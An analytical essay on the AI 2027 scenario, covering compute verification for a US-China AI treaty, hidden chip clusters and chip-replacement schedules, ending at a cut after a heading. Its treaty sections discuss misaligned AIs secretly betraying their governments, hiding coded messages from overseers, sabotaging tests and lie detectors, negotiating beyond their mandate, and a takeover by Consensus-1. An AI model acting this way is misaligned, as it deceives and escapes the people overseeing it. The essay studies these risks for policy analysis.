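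Better algorithms weaken the rule further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, algorithms would become 20 times as efficient in about 2.7 years (3^2.7 ≈ 20), and a project with a twentieth of the compute could then match the old full-scale training runs. The actual time depends on how much AI speeds up the hidden research.

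| Point in the story | DeepCent's research speed with all its compute | Speed with a hidden 5% | Time to make algorithms 20 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps with research | 1 | 0.05 | 55 years |
| August 2027 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.5 years |
| December 2027 | about 50 (estimated) | 2.5 | 13 months |
| February 2028 | 150 | 7.5 | 4 months |

Speeds in the table are multiples of ordinary human progress. The results are rough because they extend a past trend and ignore diminishing returns. Still, a twentyfold gain takes a little more than four halvings of the computing needed for training, and in one example Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that five to ten might remain for a model like GPT-4. A single discovery could also provide much of the gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required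 by a factor of 7.2.

A 5% cluster is therefore nearly harmless while people do the research, but it becomes dangerous within months once a superhuman AI does it. The scenario calculates relative speed correctly, but 5% of a superhuman AI's research speed can still be faster than any human laboratory has ever worked.

Theft would shorten the time further, because a country with a stolen model doesn't have to train one. In February 2028 OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Safer-3. The hidden Chinese cluster of 500,000 H100 equivalents would have about 1% of OpenBrain's compute, enough to run about 4,000 copies at the same speed. Those copies could not win a research race against OpenBrain's 400,000, but they could plan cyberattacks or design weapons, which need less compute than AI research.

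Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that a long moratorium would favor whichever country was better at smuggling and spying. Scher and colleagues argue that hidden chips would not matter less as the declared total grew, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If 500,000 chips are enough to train a dangerous model, hiding that many is dangerous however many millions the inspectors are watching.

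### How strict the limits would have to be

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, shows what a treaty would require if its authors took small hidden projects seriously. It limits training by the total number of calculations:

- A training run above 10²² calculations needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the site.
- Further training of a model that existed before the agreement must stay below 10²³.
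- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility under monitoring.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training, because an undeclared cluster of 16 would need about a week to reach 10²² calculations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

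The same assumptions give the times for larger clusters. The last column is for a training run of 10²⁸ calculations, the size that OpenBrain's new datacenters make possible early in AI 2027.

| Undeclared H100s | Could inspectors find them? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Likely to be difficult | 2 years | 20,000 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 320 years |
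| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 32 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 3 years |
| 500,000 | Yes, unless spread over many sites | 34 minutes | 8 months |

If only the largest training runs are dangerous, the inspectors' job looks manageable, since any cluster that could finish one in a reasonable time is big enough to find. Their job looks much harder if models trained with 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, could become dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because algorithms keep improving.

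Without limits on research, even 16 chips would soon be too many. If efficiency tripled every year, the limit would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years. By MIRI's comparison, that is roughly as powerful as two to six home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This research is even harder to inspect than chips.

These rules would have come too late for the December 2027 talks. The draft gives countries 120 days to find their chips, register them and move them into declared facilities. If the diplomats had signed it on December 1, the deadline would have been March 30, 2028, when OpenBrain was about to complete a superintelligence. The more fundamental problem is that the draft is meant to stop countries from training AI that can automate AI research, and by December 2027 both sides already have such AI. It could do harm without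 further training, so inspectors would have to monitor everything the models did, which Scher and colleagues warn would require more invasive measures.

### Whether the checks are ready

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG devices to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big datacenters planned for the second half of the decade. Devices built into new chips can't meet that date. The two authors estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add them to all the leading designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne finished their report, this total of 3.7 to 7.9 years means that older chips would remain useful until sometime between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

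Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker. Engineers could replace a server's network card with one that also acts as the guarantee processor, or plug a processor into a spare slot. An early prototype measured power use from outside. But an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one. Scher and colleagues expect engineers to need two to five years to make the devices secure enough, and think this kind of retrofitting could then take one to two years if inspectors already know where the chips are. Counting from their November 2025 report, the work would end in late 2028 at the earliest, about a year after the December 2027 talks.

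Software alone would be faster still, and mathematicians have developed proofs that can show a computer performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by the Washington think tank IFP, says these proofs remain "egregiously expensive" for AI and therefore favors secure hardware. IFP also recommends a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes, shared laboratories for testing hardware, and prizes for verification technology. These recommendations suggest that the technology is promising but not ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, though they admit that early ones may be less secure.

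The AI systems in the story could speed up the design but would help much less with installation, since people have to open the servers, attach the boxes and watch the other country's technicians do the same.

The August 2026 essay in AI Frontiers argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this. It proposes *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computer use, question employees and walk through the datacenters. Many companies already record this information for their own purposes, so they could start by giving inspectors access to it. To look for hidden projects, auditors would count the chips manufacturers had made and sold and compare the total with the number declared.

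The dispute is mostly about secrecy. Sceptics assume that no government would accept checks that exposed its companies' secrets. They also say that devices meant to protect those secrets are not yet safe from a state that can extract keys or flip bits in a chip with a laser. The essay argues that AI companies already leak so much, through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs, that inspectors would reveal little more.

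That answer is persuasive for 2026 but less so for the scenario's December 2027, when both countries have just worked hard to stop the leaks. The amount of AI work to inspect would also be an obstacle by then. In September, OpenBrain's fast-running copies of Agent-4 were already comparable to 15 million human researchers, so inspectors would need AI to help read their records. The investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face used an AI assistant to read far fewer records, and it repeatedly left out evidence.

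Human inspectors wouldn't need new technology to check a simple rule, such as a ban on giant training runs, and could probably start within weeks of an agreement. They would have much more trouble checking a rule that exempted safety research, which is the kind of rule OpenBrain would want in December 2027.

### The case that cheating would win

Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, July 2026) that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while the Communist Party let Chinese companies ignore it, so the United States would slow down and China would catch up. They compare this to Germany's secret rearmament after the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

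They also argue that with AI, inspectors have nothing to count, because the same model can draft a legal document or help with a cyberattack without any change in the country's inventory. As evidence that governments can't even control hardware, they cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 with lying about the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters also found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

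Inspectors in Chinese datacenters and sealed devices on Chinese chips are meant to keep a treaty from relying on each country to police itself. If it did rely on that, the argument about courts would be decisive. The Versailles example shows a different weakness, since other countries knew about the German violations and did nothing, as Dodge and Hochberg themselves note. A president who had built a campaign around a treaty might also prefer to overlook a broken seal. But punishing a violation would be easier than it was in the 1930s, because the United States could resume its own research with five times China's compute instead of sending an army.

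The claim that there is nothing to count is true of what models do, but chips can be counted. Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China hardware, including chips "already in the wild," which would require finding and counting them. (According to a note at the end of their article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim.) Production is also unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, two or three companies dominate production of the special memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

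China's own factories are the weak point in that reply. In AI 2027, they make chips about three years behind the best, and their output would not appear in the records of TSMC or Nvidia. If China built up a secret stock, it would most likely use chips from these factories, and it might start years before any talks began. Inspectors would need to get access to the factories and estimate past production from the equipment and supplies there.

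China's national government might not know about every datacenter in the country. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay that draws on research on Chinese politics, gives many reasons to expect treaty mechanisms to fail in China. For instance, a provincial government that had invested in a datacenter might hide it from national officials as well as from foreigners.

Max Harms of MIRI expects "lots of 'cheating'" by both countries, which would appear to cooperate while secretly continuing research. This is harder to answer than the argument based on Chinese dishonesty, because if both governments planned to cheat, both would want weak inspections. Each might accept a flaw while they design the device together, hoping to be the only one to exploit it. Harms thinks only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve even with the help of advanced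 AI.

AI 2027 already allows for cheating on both sides, but argues that small secret projects can't keep up with large monitored ones. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A takes a similar view and estimates that about 99% of AI compute sits in large datacenters that countries could declare. This argument is strong in 2026, when even a 5% cluster would need decades to make up for its lack of chips, but weak by February 2028, when the same cluster might need four months.

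The two governments could learn a lot before then, without first agreeing on any limit. Each could give the other's best engineers a sealed chip to break into, then publish the results. They could also let inspectors estimate the output of one Chinese and one American-allied chip factory, and compare the estimates with the true figures. If the engineers kept getting in unnoticed, or the estimates were off by hundreds of thousands of chips, the leaders in the story would be right to doubt what their own engineers had promised.

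## Step five: two AI systems negotiate the treaty in July 2028

In July 2028, a month after the summit breaks down, DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China, and Safer-4 accepts. The two systems divide the resources of outer space. They write a peace treaty to hide this deal, and both governments accept it. China's leaders know only about the treaty, and in 2030 their own AI helps overthrow them.

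The treaty is therefore poor evidence that rival governments can settle an AI race, because one of them doesn't know what it has agreed to. It also turns out well only because Safer-4 has the goals its makers intended, whereas in the race ending two AI systems make nearly the same deal and humanity dies.

### The offer

DeepCent-2 admits to Safer-4 that it is completely misaligned. It wants power, compute and certain kinds of information, similar to what helped it solve tasks during training. Ideally it would pursue interesting research forever and spread through space to collect resources. It considers the Chinese population an obstacle and asks what Safer-4 would offer in return for its help.

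The admission would be dangerous if Beijing learned of it, so DeepCent-2 makes it in a way that can be denied. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that DeepCent-2 could hide coded phrases in writing that it publishes. Safer-4 would understand them, but people would have to trust Safer-4's interpretation. The offer is safer still because China's leaders already dismissed one American warning about DeepCent-2 as a trick at the June summit. American officials could repeat the warning under a lie detector test, but China would not trust an American detector, and DeepCent-2 could sabotage a Chinese one.

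DeepCent-2 also has reason to act quickly, because its position is getting worse. At the speeds the two projects reached in February, the American lead grows by four to nine years of ordinary algorithmic progress every month, or 20 to 45 years by July. DeepCent-2 can get the best terms by negotiating while China's armed forces can still do serious damage. China's leaders have the same reason to settle early, but they also want to stay in power. DeepCent-2 doesn't care who governs China, so it can accept terms they would refuse.

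Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training succeeded. It expects that the Americans it serves will one day ask it to fill the universe with utopian colonies of Americans and their allies. They are not yet ambitious enough to want this, so Safer-4 is bargaining for something nobody has asked it to get.

### Dividing outer space

Safer-4 receives the property rights to most of the resources in space because the American side is more powerful, and DeepCent-2 receives the rest. The two systems calculate the shares using something like game theory, but AI 2027 gives no figures. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do almost anything it likes on Earth. DeepCent-2 would also help replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in exchange for a few percent more of the resources in space.

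But relative power can leave a wide range of shares that both systems would accept. *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen's critique of the similar deal in the race ending, imagines a fight between the American and Chinese systems in which there is a 50% chance that both are destroyed, a 40% chance that the American system wins and a 10% chance that the Chinese one does. If each system values space in proportion to how much it gets, each should accept any share larger than its chance of winning. The American share could then lie anywhere between 40% and 90%.

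Two sensible rules give different answers within that range:

- Dividing space according to the odds of winning gives the American system 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80%.
- Dividing the benefit of peace equally gives it 40 + (50 ÷ 2) = 65%.

The stronger side might not get most of space. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing AI companies, three systems make a similar bargain in December 2027. The misaligned Agent-4 and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, yet they obtain 75% of space between them. The aligned American model, Elara-3, settles for 25% because it wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause and prefers a smaller, certain share to the risk of losing everything.

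An AI that cares about people is easier to threaten than one that doesn't. DeepCent-2 has access to China's military, so it could threaten Safer-4 in the same way and demand much more than its chance of winning would justify. The slowdown ending therefore seems to give the Americans better terms than they would get. This hardly affects whether a deal is possible, though, because even a quarter of space is far more than humanity could use for a very long time.

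### The public treaty and Consensus-1

The two systems don't trust each other, so they need a way to bind each other to the bargain. They write what Kokotajlo and colleagues call a "decoy" treaty, which gives both countries "practically everything they want," and design Consensus-1 to enforce it. Both governments agree to run Consensus-1 on their own computers to guarantee the peace. It will also enforce the secret division of space, so China's leaders would be installing a system that enforces an agreement they have never seen.

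Computer scientists have studied how programs can make binding commitments to each other. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz considered the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, although both would be better off if neither did. He let each player submit a program that could read the other player's program before making its move. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both programs cooperate. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then not cooperate.

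*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that the programs don't have to be identical. Each can cooperate if it finds a mathematical proof that the other will. Two programs of this kind cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways.

These results depend on each side being able to read the other's code and be sure that it is the code being run. Today's AI models are enormous collections of numbers that researchers only partly understand, so nobody can read them in this way. Consensus-1 is meant to avoid this problem because Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 build it together and can each examine it from the start, so neither has to read the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that building such a system will be easy once somebody knows how to align a superintelligence, since a developer who can make an AI follow a list of principles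 can also make it follow a treaty.

Gatlen doubts that the weaker system could ever be sure the joint design was sound, because a much more capable partner could hide a flaw in it. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't detect hidden defects will pay less for every car. The weaker AI, knowing the risk, would likewise demand a larger share to make up for it, perhaps larger than the stronger one would give. This is a serious objection to the July bargain too, because the American lead has grown by the equivalent of decades of ordinary progress. DeepCent-2 could insist on a simpler design it could check, but a simple enforcer might not be capable enough to police two superintelligences.

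Gatlen also thinks it would be very hard to combine two AIs' values in one successor. His intuition is that Agent-5, the American system in the race ending, has about a 90% chance of needing more than a year to copy its own values with over 99% accuracy. That would be far too slow for the slowdown ending, where chips that run treaty-compliant AI are already a significant minority by October. But Consensus-1 has an easier task in the slowdown ending, because it has to enforce a written agreement rather than share the goals of both its makers, as its namesake in the race ending must.

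Max Harms of MIRI is more confident about such deals in the race ending. He finds it plausible that the two countries would work out a treaty with AI help in 2028, a year earlier than in that story, and thinks the superintelligences could probably design a successor that divided resources fairly. In the slowdown ending, however, he expects both governments to cheat. These views are consistent, because an AI might be able to hold another AI to a deal long before either could do the same to a government that still controlled its own chips.

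The 2026 scenario has something close to the slowdown ending, but only after two other attempts ran into problems. The first left out Consensus-1, and the second had it protect the interests of many nations. The scenario's writer couldn't tell whether these failures revealed something about the world or only a lack of imagination. In the final version, the AIs are not entirely confident that they have built the secret bargain into Consensus-1 correctly.

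### Who agreed to what

| | What they know | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Everything | The division of space, the public treaty and Consensus-1 |
| The White House | Everything Safer-4 has learned, because Safer-4 reports the whole discussion | The public treaty and, it seems, the secret bargain |
| The Chinese government | The public treaty | The public treaty |
| The American and Chinese public | The public treaty | They welcome it, but the story includes no vote on it |
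| Other countries | The public treaty | Nothing |

The White House gives up much less than the word "treaty" implies. According to Safer-3, one way to win the race that the President chose in February was to destroy China "from the inside without firing a shot." Under the July bargain, he would get this and most of outer space. In 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup supported by drones leads to elections. Other countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

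Kokotajlo and colleagues give more ordinary reasons for the two governments' decision. People are uneasy about the speed of change, public opinion favors a deal, and the AIs make a convincing case that each side can check the other's compliance. These reasons could also persuade leaders to accept an honest treaty. But the President has another reason that he can't mention in public, so his signature doesn't show that a government on the verge of winning would give up its advantage.

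China's consent would not survive a legal challenge. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state cancel its consent if another negotiating state deceived it into signing or corrupted its representative. China could argue both, because the American side knows the treaty is a decoy, and DeepCent-2, which effectively runs China's side of the talks, has accepted a share of space in return for betraying its government. By the time China's leaders discover this, they are losing power.

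Governments have hidden one agreement behind another before. In August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union announced a non-aggression pact and secretly agreed to divide eastern Europe. Germany broke the pact less than two years later. Both governments knew the secret terms, but the countries they were dividing did not. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, the secret agreement trades away one of the governments that sign the public treaty.

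The American people don't consent to the secret bargain either. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and the President could hardly ask senators to approve terms he was hiding from them. The bargain would also bind every later president, since Consensus-1 puts the treaty above any future order, whereas a country can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. Rodriguez and Cox say AI 2027 ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and a permanent agreement known only to a few officials and two AI systems fits the second description.

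The tabletop exercises are slightly better evidence about governments, because people make the decisions in them. In a comment on the 2026 scenario, Kokotajlo said that months of upheaval followed by a "Grand Treaty" seemed too fast and too optimistic to him, but that such things happen quite often when his team runs the exercises. But the players don't lose a country or an election if they sign the wrong agreement, so they may be more willing to compromise than real leaders.

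An honest treaty would have to let the Chinese Communist Party stay in power, which the July bargain does not, and offer the Americans more than they expected to gain by waiting. Human diplomats fail to agree on such terms in December 2027, and DeepCent-2's betrayal means the two AIs don't have to find them.

### The same treaty in the race ending

| | Slowdown ending, 2028 | Race ending, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
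| American system | Safer-4, aligned | Agent-5, loyal to the misaligned Agent-4 |
| Chinese system | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent's AI, misaligned |
| Public promise | Lasting peace between the two countries | An end to the arms buildup, and AI for the benefit of all humanity |
| Job of Consensus-1 | To enforce the public and secret agreements | Officially, to help everyone flourish; in fact, to pursue the goals of both AIs |
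| Verification | Each country replaces its chips under international monitoring | The same |
| Humans who know the real terms | The White House | Nobody |
| Result | People survive and settle the solar system | An AI kills almost everyone in 2030 |

The inspectors in the race ending have no violation to find, because both countries replace their old AI systems as promised and Consensus-1 does what its designers built it to do. Better monitoring would only have made Consensus-1's takeover more certain.

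AI 2027 gives the two versions of Consensus-1 different purposes. The slowdown version enforces a written treaty, while the race version is supposed to do what is good for people. This difference doesn't explain why the slowdown ending is so much better. A treaty might be safer than such a broad goal because the White House could at least read it, but two misaligned systems could write one that protected nobody.

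The important difference between the two endings is which AI negotiates with DeepCent's. DeepCent's AI cares little about people in either ending. In 2028 it negotiates with a system that wants people to live, and since it doesn't care much about Earth, it lets that system do what it wants there. In 2029 neither system wants to protect people. Consensus-1 builds around them for about three months, then decides they are in its way.

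For most people, life after superintelligence looks much the same in both endings until then. AI 2027 uses the same sentence in each, changing only the AI's name, to describe AI copies in government "managing the economic transition so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced." In both, cures for diseases arrive, governments grow rich, and trust in AI grows, so citizens could not tell from any of this which ending they were living in.

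The White House can't be sure of its own AI either. When OpenBrain completes Safer-4 in April, the alignment team knows it would discover any misalignment too late. AI systems have written most of the tests and most of the argument that the model is safe. A misaligned Safer-4 could give the President a convincing account of its talk with DeepCent-2 that leaves out something important. The Americans suspect DeepCent-2 of sabotaging its tests, but they can't fully rule out that Safer-4 did the same.

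In AI 2027, the outcome depends on whether the American system is aligned, but its nationality isn't essential. An aligned Chinese system negotiating with a misaligned American one might also have secured Earth while giving up little, as long as it was strong enough to make a deal worthwhile for the American system. The scenario has no ending in which this could happen.

### The strongest and weakest assumptions

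The weakest assumption is that Safer-4 is aligned. OpenBrain goes from Safer-1, which is misaligned, to an aligned superintelligence in about five months. People can read Safer-2's reasoning, but they rely largely on Safer-2 to check Safer-3, which then designs Safer-4. A mistake in one model can pass to the next. If each of these two handovers had a 90% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that both did would be 81%. The story goes on to a system called Safer-∞, and more handovers would lower the chance further, to 35% after ten.

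Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their technical assumptions about alignment are optimistic. They estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do without AI what OpenBrain does with it. The alignment plan could still work, because the AI researchers are extremely fast and the people supervising them start with a model whose reasoning they can read. But the treaty's benefits all depend on the plan working.

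Given the earlier events, DeepCent-2's misalignment is the best-supported assumption. DeepCent has even less expertise in aligning advanced AI than OpenBrain had in August 2027, and the Chinese government orders it to use a method that is not expected to slow it down. The company picks one that everyone in the room thinks is likely to work. Choosing a method this way might succeed by luck, but it isn't reliable.

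The assumption that both governments follow AI advice is also fairly strong by July, because both already depend on it. China's leaders would still have to accept an enforcer that an American AI had helped design, only weeks after they refused to let Americans examine DeepCent-2. The 2026 scenario gives three reasons for a similar decision: leaders think the treaty is narrower than it is, the AIs can easily fool them, and they have few alternatives except war. All three apply to Beijing here.

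It is harder to judge whether both systems could trust Consensus-1. Safer-4 would need to know how to align a new superintelligence, so this assumption depends heavily on the success of OpenBrain's own alignment work. DeepCent-2 would need a way to check the result, and research on programs that read each other's code shows only that such checks are possible in much simpler cases.

Governments could sign the treaty even if Safer-4 were misaligned, just as they sign one negotiated by misaligned AIs in the race ending. It is therefore more plausible that two superintelligences would persuade their governments to accept a joint plan than that the plan would turn out well for people.

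### Why only the American AI is aligned

Some critics object that AI 2027 never shows an aligned Chinese superintelligence, while the American one is aligned in one of the endings. Worrying about safety then amounts to wanting the United States to win, and a reader in Washington could easily conclude that the main danger is China building superintelligence first. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, too, the Chinese model is misaligned and one of the American models is not.

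Defenders reply that the story's outcome depends on alignment rather than nationality. Agent-4 is American and also misaligned, and the race ending shows the consequences of continuing to use it. DeepCent-2 is misaligned because its makers are behind and in a hurry. If China had five times the compute and the United States were trying to catch up, then by the same reasoning the Chinese system would be safe and the American one dangerous.

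This answers the charge that the scenario treats Chinese engineers as careless by nature. It doesn't fully answer the complaint about the plot, because AI 2027 chooses which country has time to be careful. OpenBrain also has a working alignment method from January 2028 and could have offered it to DeepCent, whose misaligned model threatens Americans too. In June, however, the Americans offer only to examine the model or supply tests for it.

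Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that the model involved in the break-in at Hugging Face ran on American chips in an American datacenter for an American company. The break-in is therefore not evidence that misalignment is mainly a Chinese problem. A ban on Chinese models in the United States, which the administration was reportedly considering, would not have stopped it.

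The objection affects the treaty as well as the story's politics. If DeepCent-2 were loyal to China, it would not make a secret offer in July, and it would probably warn Beijing about any treaty that hid one. The two governments would have to return to the disagreements that ended the June summit, each advised by an equally loyal superintelligence.

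## Step six: both sides replace their chips

In August 2028, a month after the treaty, factories begin converting to make chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI. The United States and China install the new chips a batch at a time and plan to finish together after "several months." By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total, and tensions have eased.

Having both countries replace their chips at the same pace is a sound way to discourage either from backing out halfway. The schedule is much harder to believe, because at likely 2028 production rates, the swap would use up the world's entire output of AI chips for 10 to 15 months.

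### What a treaty chip does

An ordinary AI chip runs whatever model its owner loads. A treaty chip might check each model for a digital signature and refuse to run it without one, much as a phone can refuse software that its maker hasn't approved. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor beside each AI chip could enforce such a rule.

AI 2027 first describes hardware that can run only Consensus-1, the AI that the two superintelligences design to enforce the treaty, and later chips that can run any compliant AI. The second version fits the story better, since copies of Safer-4 are still at work in October. But it requires someone to decide which models comply, and Consensus-1 is the obvious candidate.

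The story's chips are only "tamper-evident," which wouldn't deter a country that had decided to break the treaty openly. If its engineers could unlock the chips in two weeks, its government could regain use of every treaty chip on its soil in that time. The chips would therefore have to destroy themselves when someone opened them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of such chips as medium and puts them one to five years away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), however, describes the security problems as severe and unsolved, and warns that a flaw could force governments to replace millions of expensive chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government start early by giving Nvidia a defense contract to design verification hardware and using the Defense Production Act to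 put it ahead of other work. Superhuman AI could shorten the design work, but engineers would still have to attack real chips to test the locks.

### Why both sides replace their chips together

Suppose each country starts with 100 AI chips and replaces them with treaty chips, which neither would use in a conflict. A country's gain from reneging is the number of old chips it still has minus the number its rival still has. On a matched schedule, both countries have replaced the same share of their old chips, while on an unmatched schedule one has begun replacing them and the other hasn't.

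| Share replaced | Matched: gain for either country | Unmatched: gain for the country that hasn't started | Unmatched: gain for the country that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 − 90 = 0 | 100 − 90 = 10 | 90 − 100 = −10 |
| 50% | 50 − 50 = 0 | 100 − 50 = 50 | 50 − 100 = −50 |
| 90% | 10 − 10 = 0 | 100 − 10 = 90 | 10 − 100 = −90 |

If one country waits while the other replaces its chips, the waiting country is increasingly tempted to renege, and by the end it has ten times as many usable chips as the other. Neither country would therefore agree to go first. If both replace their chips at the same pace, neither can gain an advantage in chips by reneging at any point.

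If the two countries replace their chips in small batches, say ten at a time, and inspect each other after every batch, a country that skips a batch gets ahead by only ten old chips. Near the end, though, even ten is a decisive lead, because the other country has none left. By then the treaty has to depend on something other than the balance of old chips.

The two countries in the story also have very unequal amounts of compute. If both replace the same percentage of their chips, the United States keeps its seven-to-one advantage in unlocked compute at every stage, with 63 units to China's 9, then 35 to 5, then 7 to 1. The schedule would stop China from falling further behind, but it would not remove the American lead that frightened China in December 2027.

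Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the two sides could replace their most important chips first, so that either would lose a lot by backing out, even early on. The American government would have few owners to deal with, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But it would have many buildings to visit, because the sixty-odd giant sites in operation or under construction last July accounted for only about 27% of deployed compute (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

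### Whether a supermajority is enough

In the story, treaty chips run AI that is bound to defend the treaty. Once these chips are a supermajority in both countries, attacking the other side "would require winning a tough civil war first," because a government would have to defeat the AI running most of its own army and industry. Inspectors therefore don't need to find every chip.

Adding the treaty chips to the defending side changes the calculation. In the next table, the United States again has 70 units and China has 10, and both replace their chips at the same pace.

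| Share replaced | American old chips | Chips opposing an American attack | Chinese old chips | Chips opposing a Chinese attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 9 + 8 = 17 | 9 | 63 + 8 = 71 |
| 50% | 35 | 5 + 40 = 45 | 5 | 35 + 40 = 75 |
| 90% | 7 | 1 + 72 = 73 | 1 | 7 + 72 = 79 |

China could never win by reneging. The United States could until the two sides were even, which happens when

70 × (1 − share replaced) = 10 × (1 − share replaced) + 80 × share replaced

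or at about 43%. If two-thirds of the chips were new, an American attacker would have 23 units against 57, so a supermajority is a reasonable requirement if compute measures strength.

Replacing a "significant minority" of the chips is not enough to end the American advantage. If it meant 30% in October, the United States would still have 49 units against 31. The White House in the story has little reason to use them, since the secret bargain already gives it most of what it wants. Under an honest treaty, though, China would have to rely on American restraint until nearly half of the chips were new.

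If China replaced its chips while the United States delayed, the United States would keep its full 70 units against China's 10 throughout. A matched schedule therefore matters more to China, the weaker side.

All of this assumes that whoever controls the chips controls the weapons. In the story, this is partly true by the summer of 2028, when AI directs the new factories and the Pentagon gets the first robots. But in May the robot army is still much smaller than the human armies, and a general could cut the robots' connection to the datacenters and fight with human soldiers and older weapons. Robots that lose that connection fall back on smaller onboard AIs, so inspectors would have to count the chips inside robots and drones as well as those in datacenters.

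Nuclear weapons are a larger gap. The treaty chips would make a conventional attack difficult, but both governments have affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If they keep to that, a president could order a launch without going through any treaty chip. To close the gap, the two countries would have to put Consensus-1 into the chain of command.

A government could also cut the power to datacenters that resisted it, but it would then lose the AI that ran its factories and much of its army. That loss is supposed to deter it, but the deterrent works only once the country can't function without AI. Leaders would also have to accept, inside their own borders, a force that would fight them if they broke the treaty. China's Communist Party insists that the army answer to the Party alone, so it would give up more by accepting such a force than by allowing any inspection.

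### How many chips there are to replace

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts compute in H100 equivalents, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Only some 12 to 16 million of these were operating, because installation takes time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the last quarter of that year at about 4.5 million, nearly two-thirds of them from Nvidia. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have since grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, factories are now making about 3.8 million a month, and total sales will reach about 53 million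 by the end of 2026.

Bogaart and colleagues also report that 72% of this compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. These shares are almost the same as those in the scenario.

There are two ways to extend the figures to 2028. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that growth would slow after the stock reached 100 million at the end of 2027, because factories would run short of wafers, the silicon discs they print chips on. Its growth rates would give about 160 million in August 2028. The forecast has been slightly low so far; it predicted 18 million for the end of 2025. If recent growth continued instead, the stock would be about 234 million in August 2028. The table counts only the 80% of each total that would belong to the United States and China.

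| | On Dean's growth rates | If recent growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to replace | 128 million | 187 million |
| World output per month in August 2028 | 8.4 million | 18.6 million |
| Time to replace two-thirds | 10 months | 7 months |
| Time to replace all | 15 months | 10 months |
| Monthly output needed to replace all in six months | 21 million | 31 million |
| The same, compared with output today | 5.7 times | 8.3 times |

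Faster growth means more chips to replace but also more factories to make the replacements, so the swap takes most of a year or longer whether growth is fast or slow. To finish in six months, factories would have to make chips 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast as they otherwise would by August 2028. Every new chip would also have to go into the swap, leaving none for third countries or for expanding datacenters.

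China would probably need longer to replace its chips. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, while Huawei shipped 132,000 that quarter. At that rate, Huawei would need more than two years to replace the Chinese stock. The world's chipmakers would need about 13 months to replace the world's stock. Either the United States would have to slow down to China's pace, or China would have to accept treaty chips from Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan, which China had been considering, would stop the replacement on both sides.

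### How long a chip takes to make

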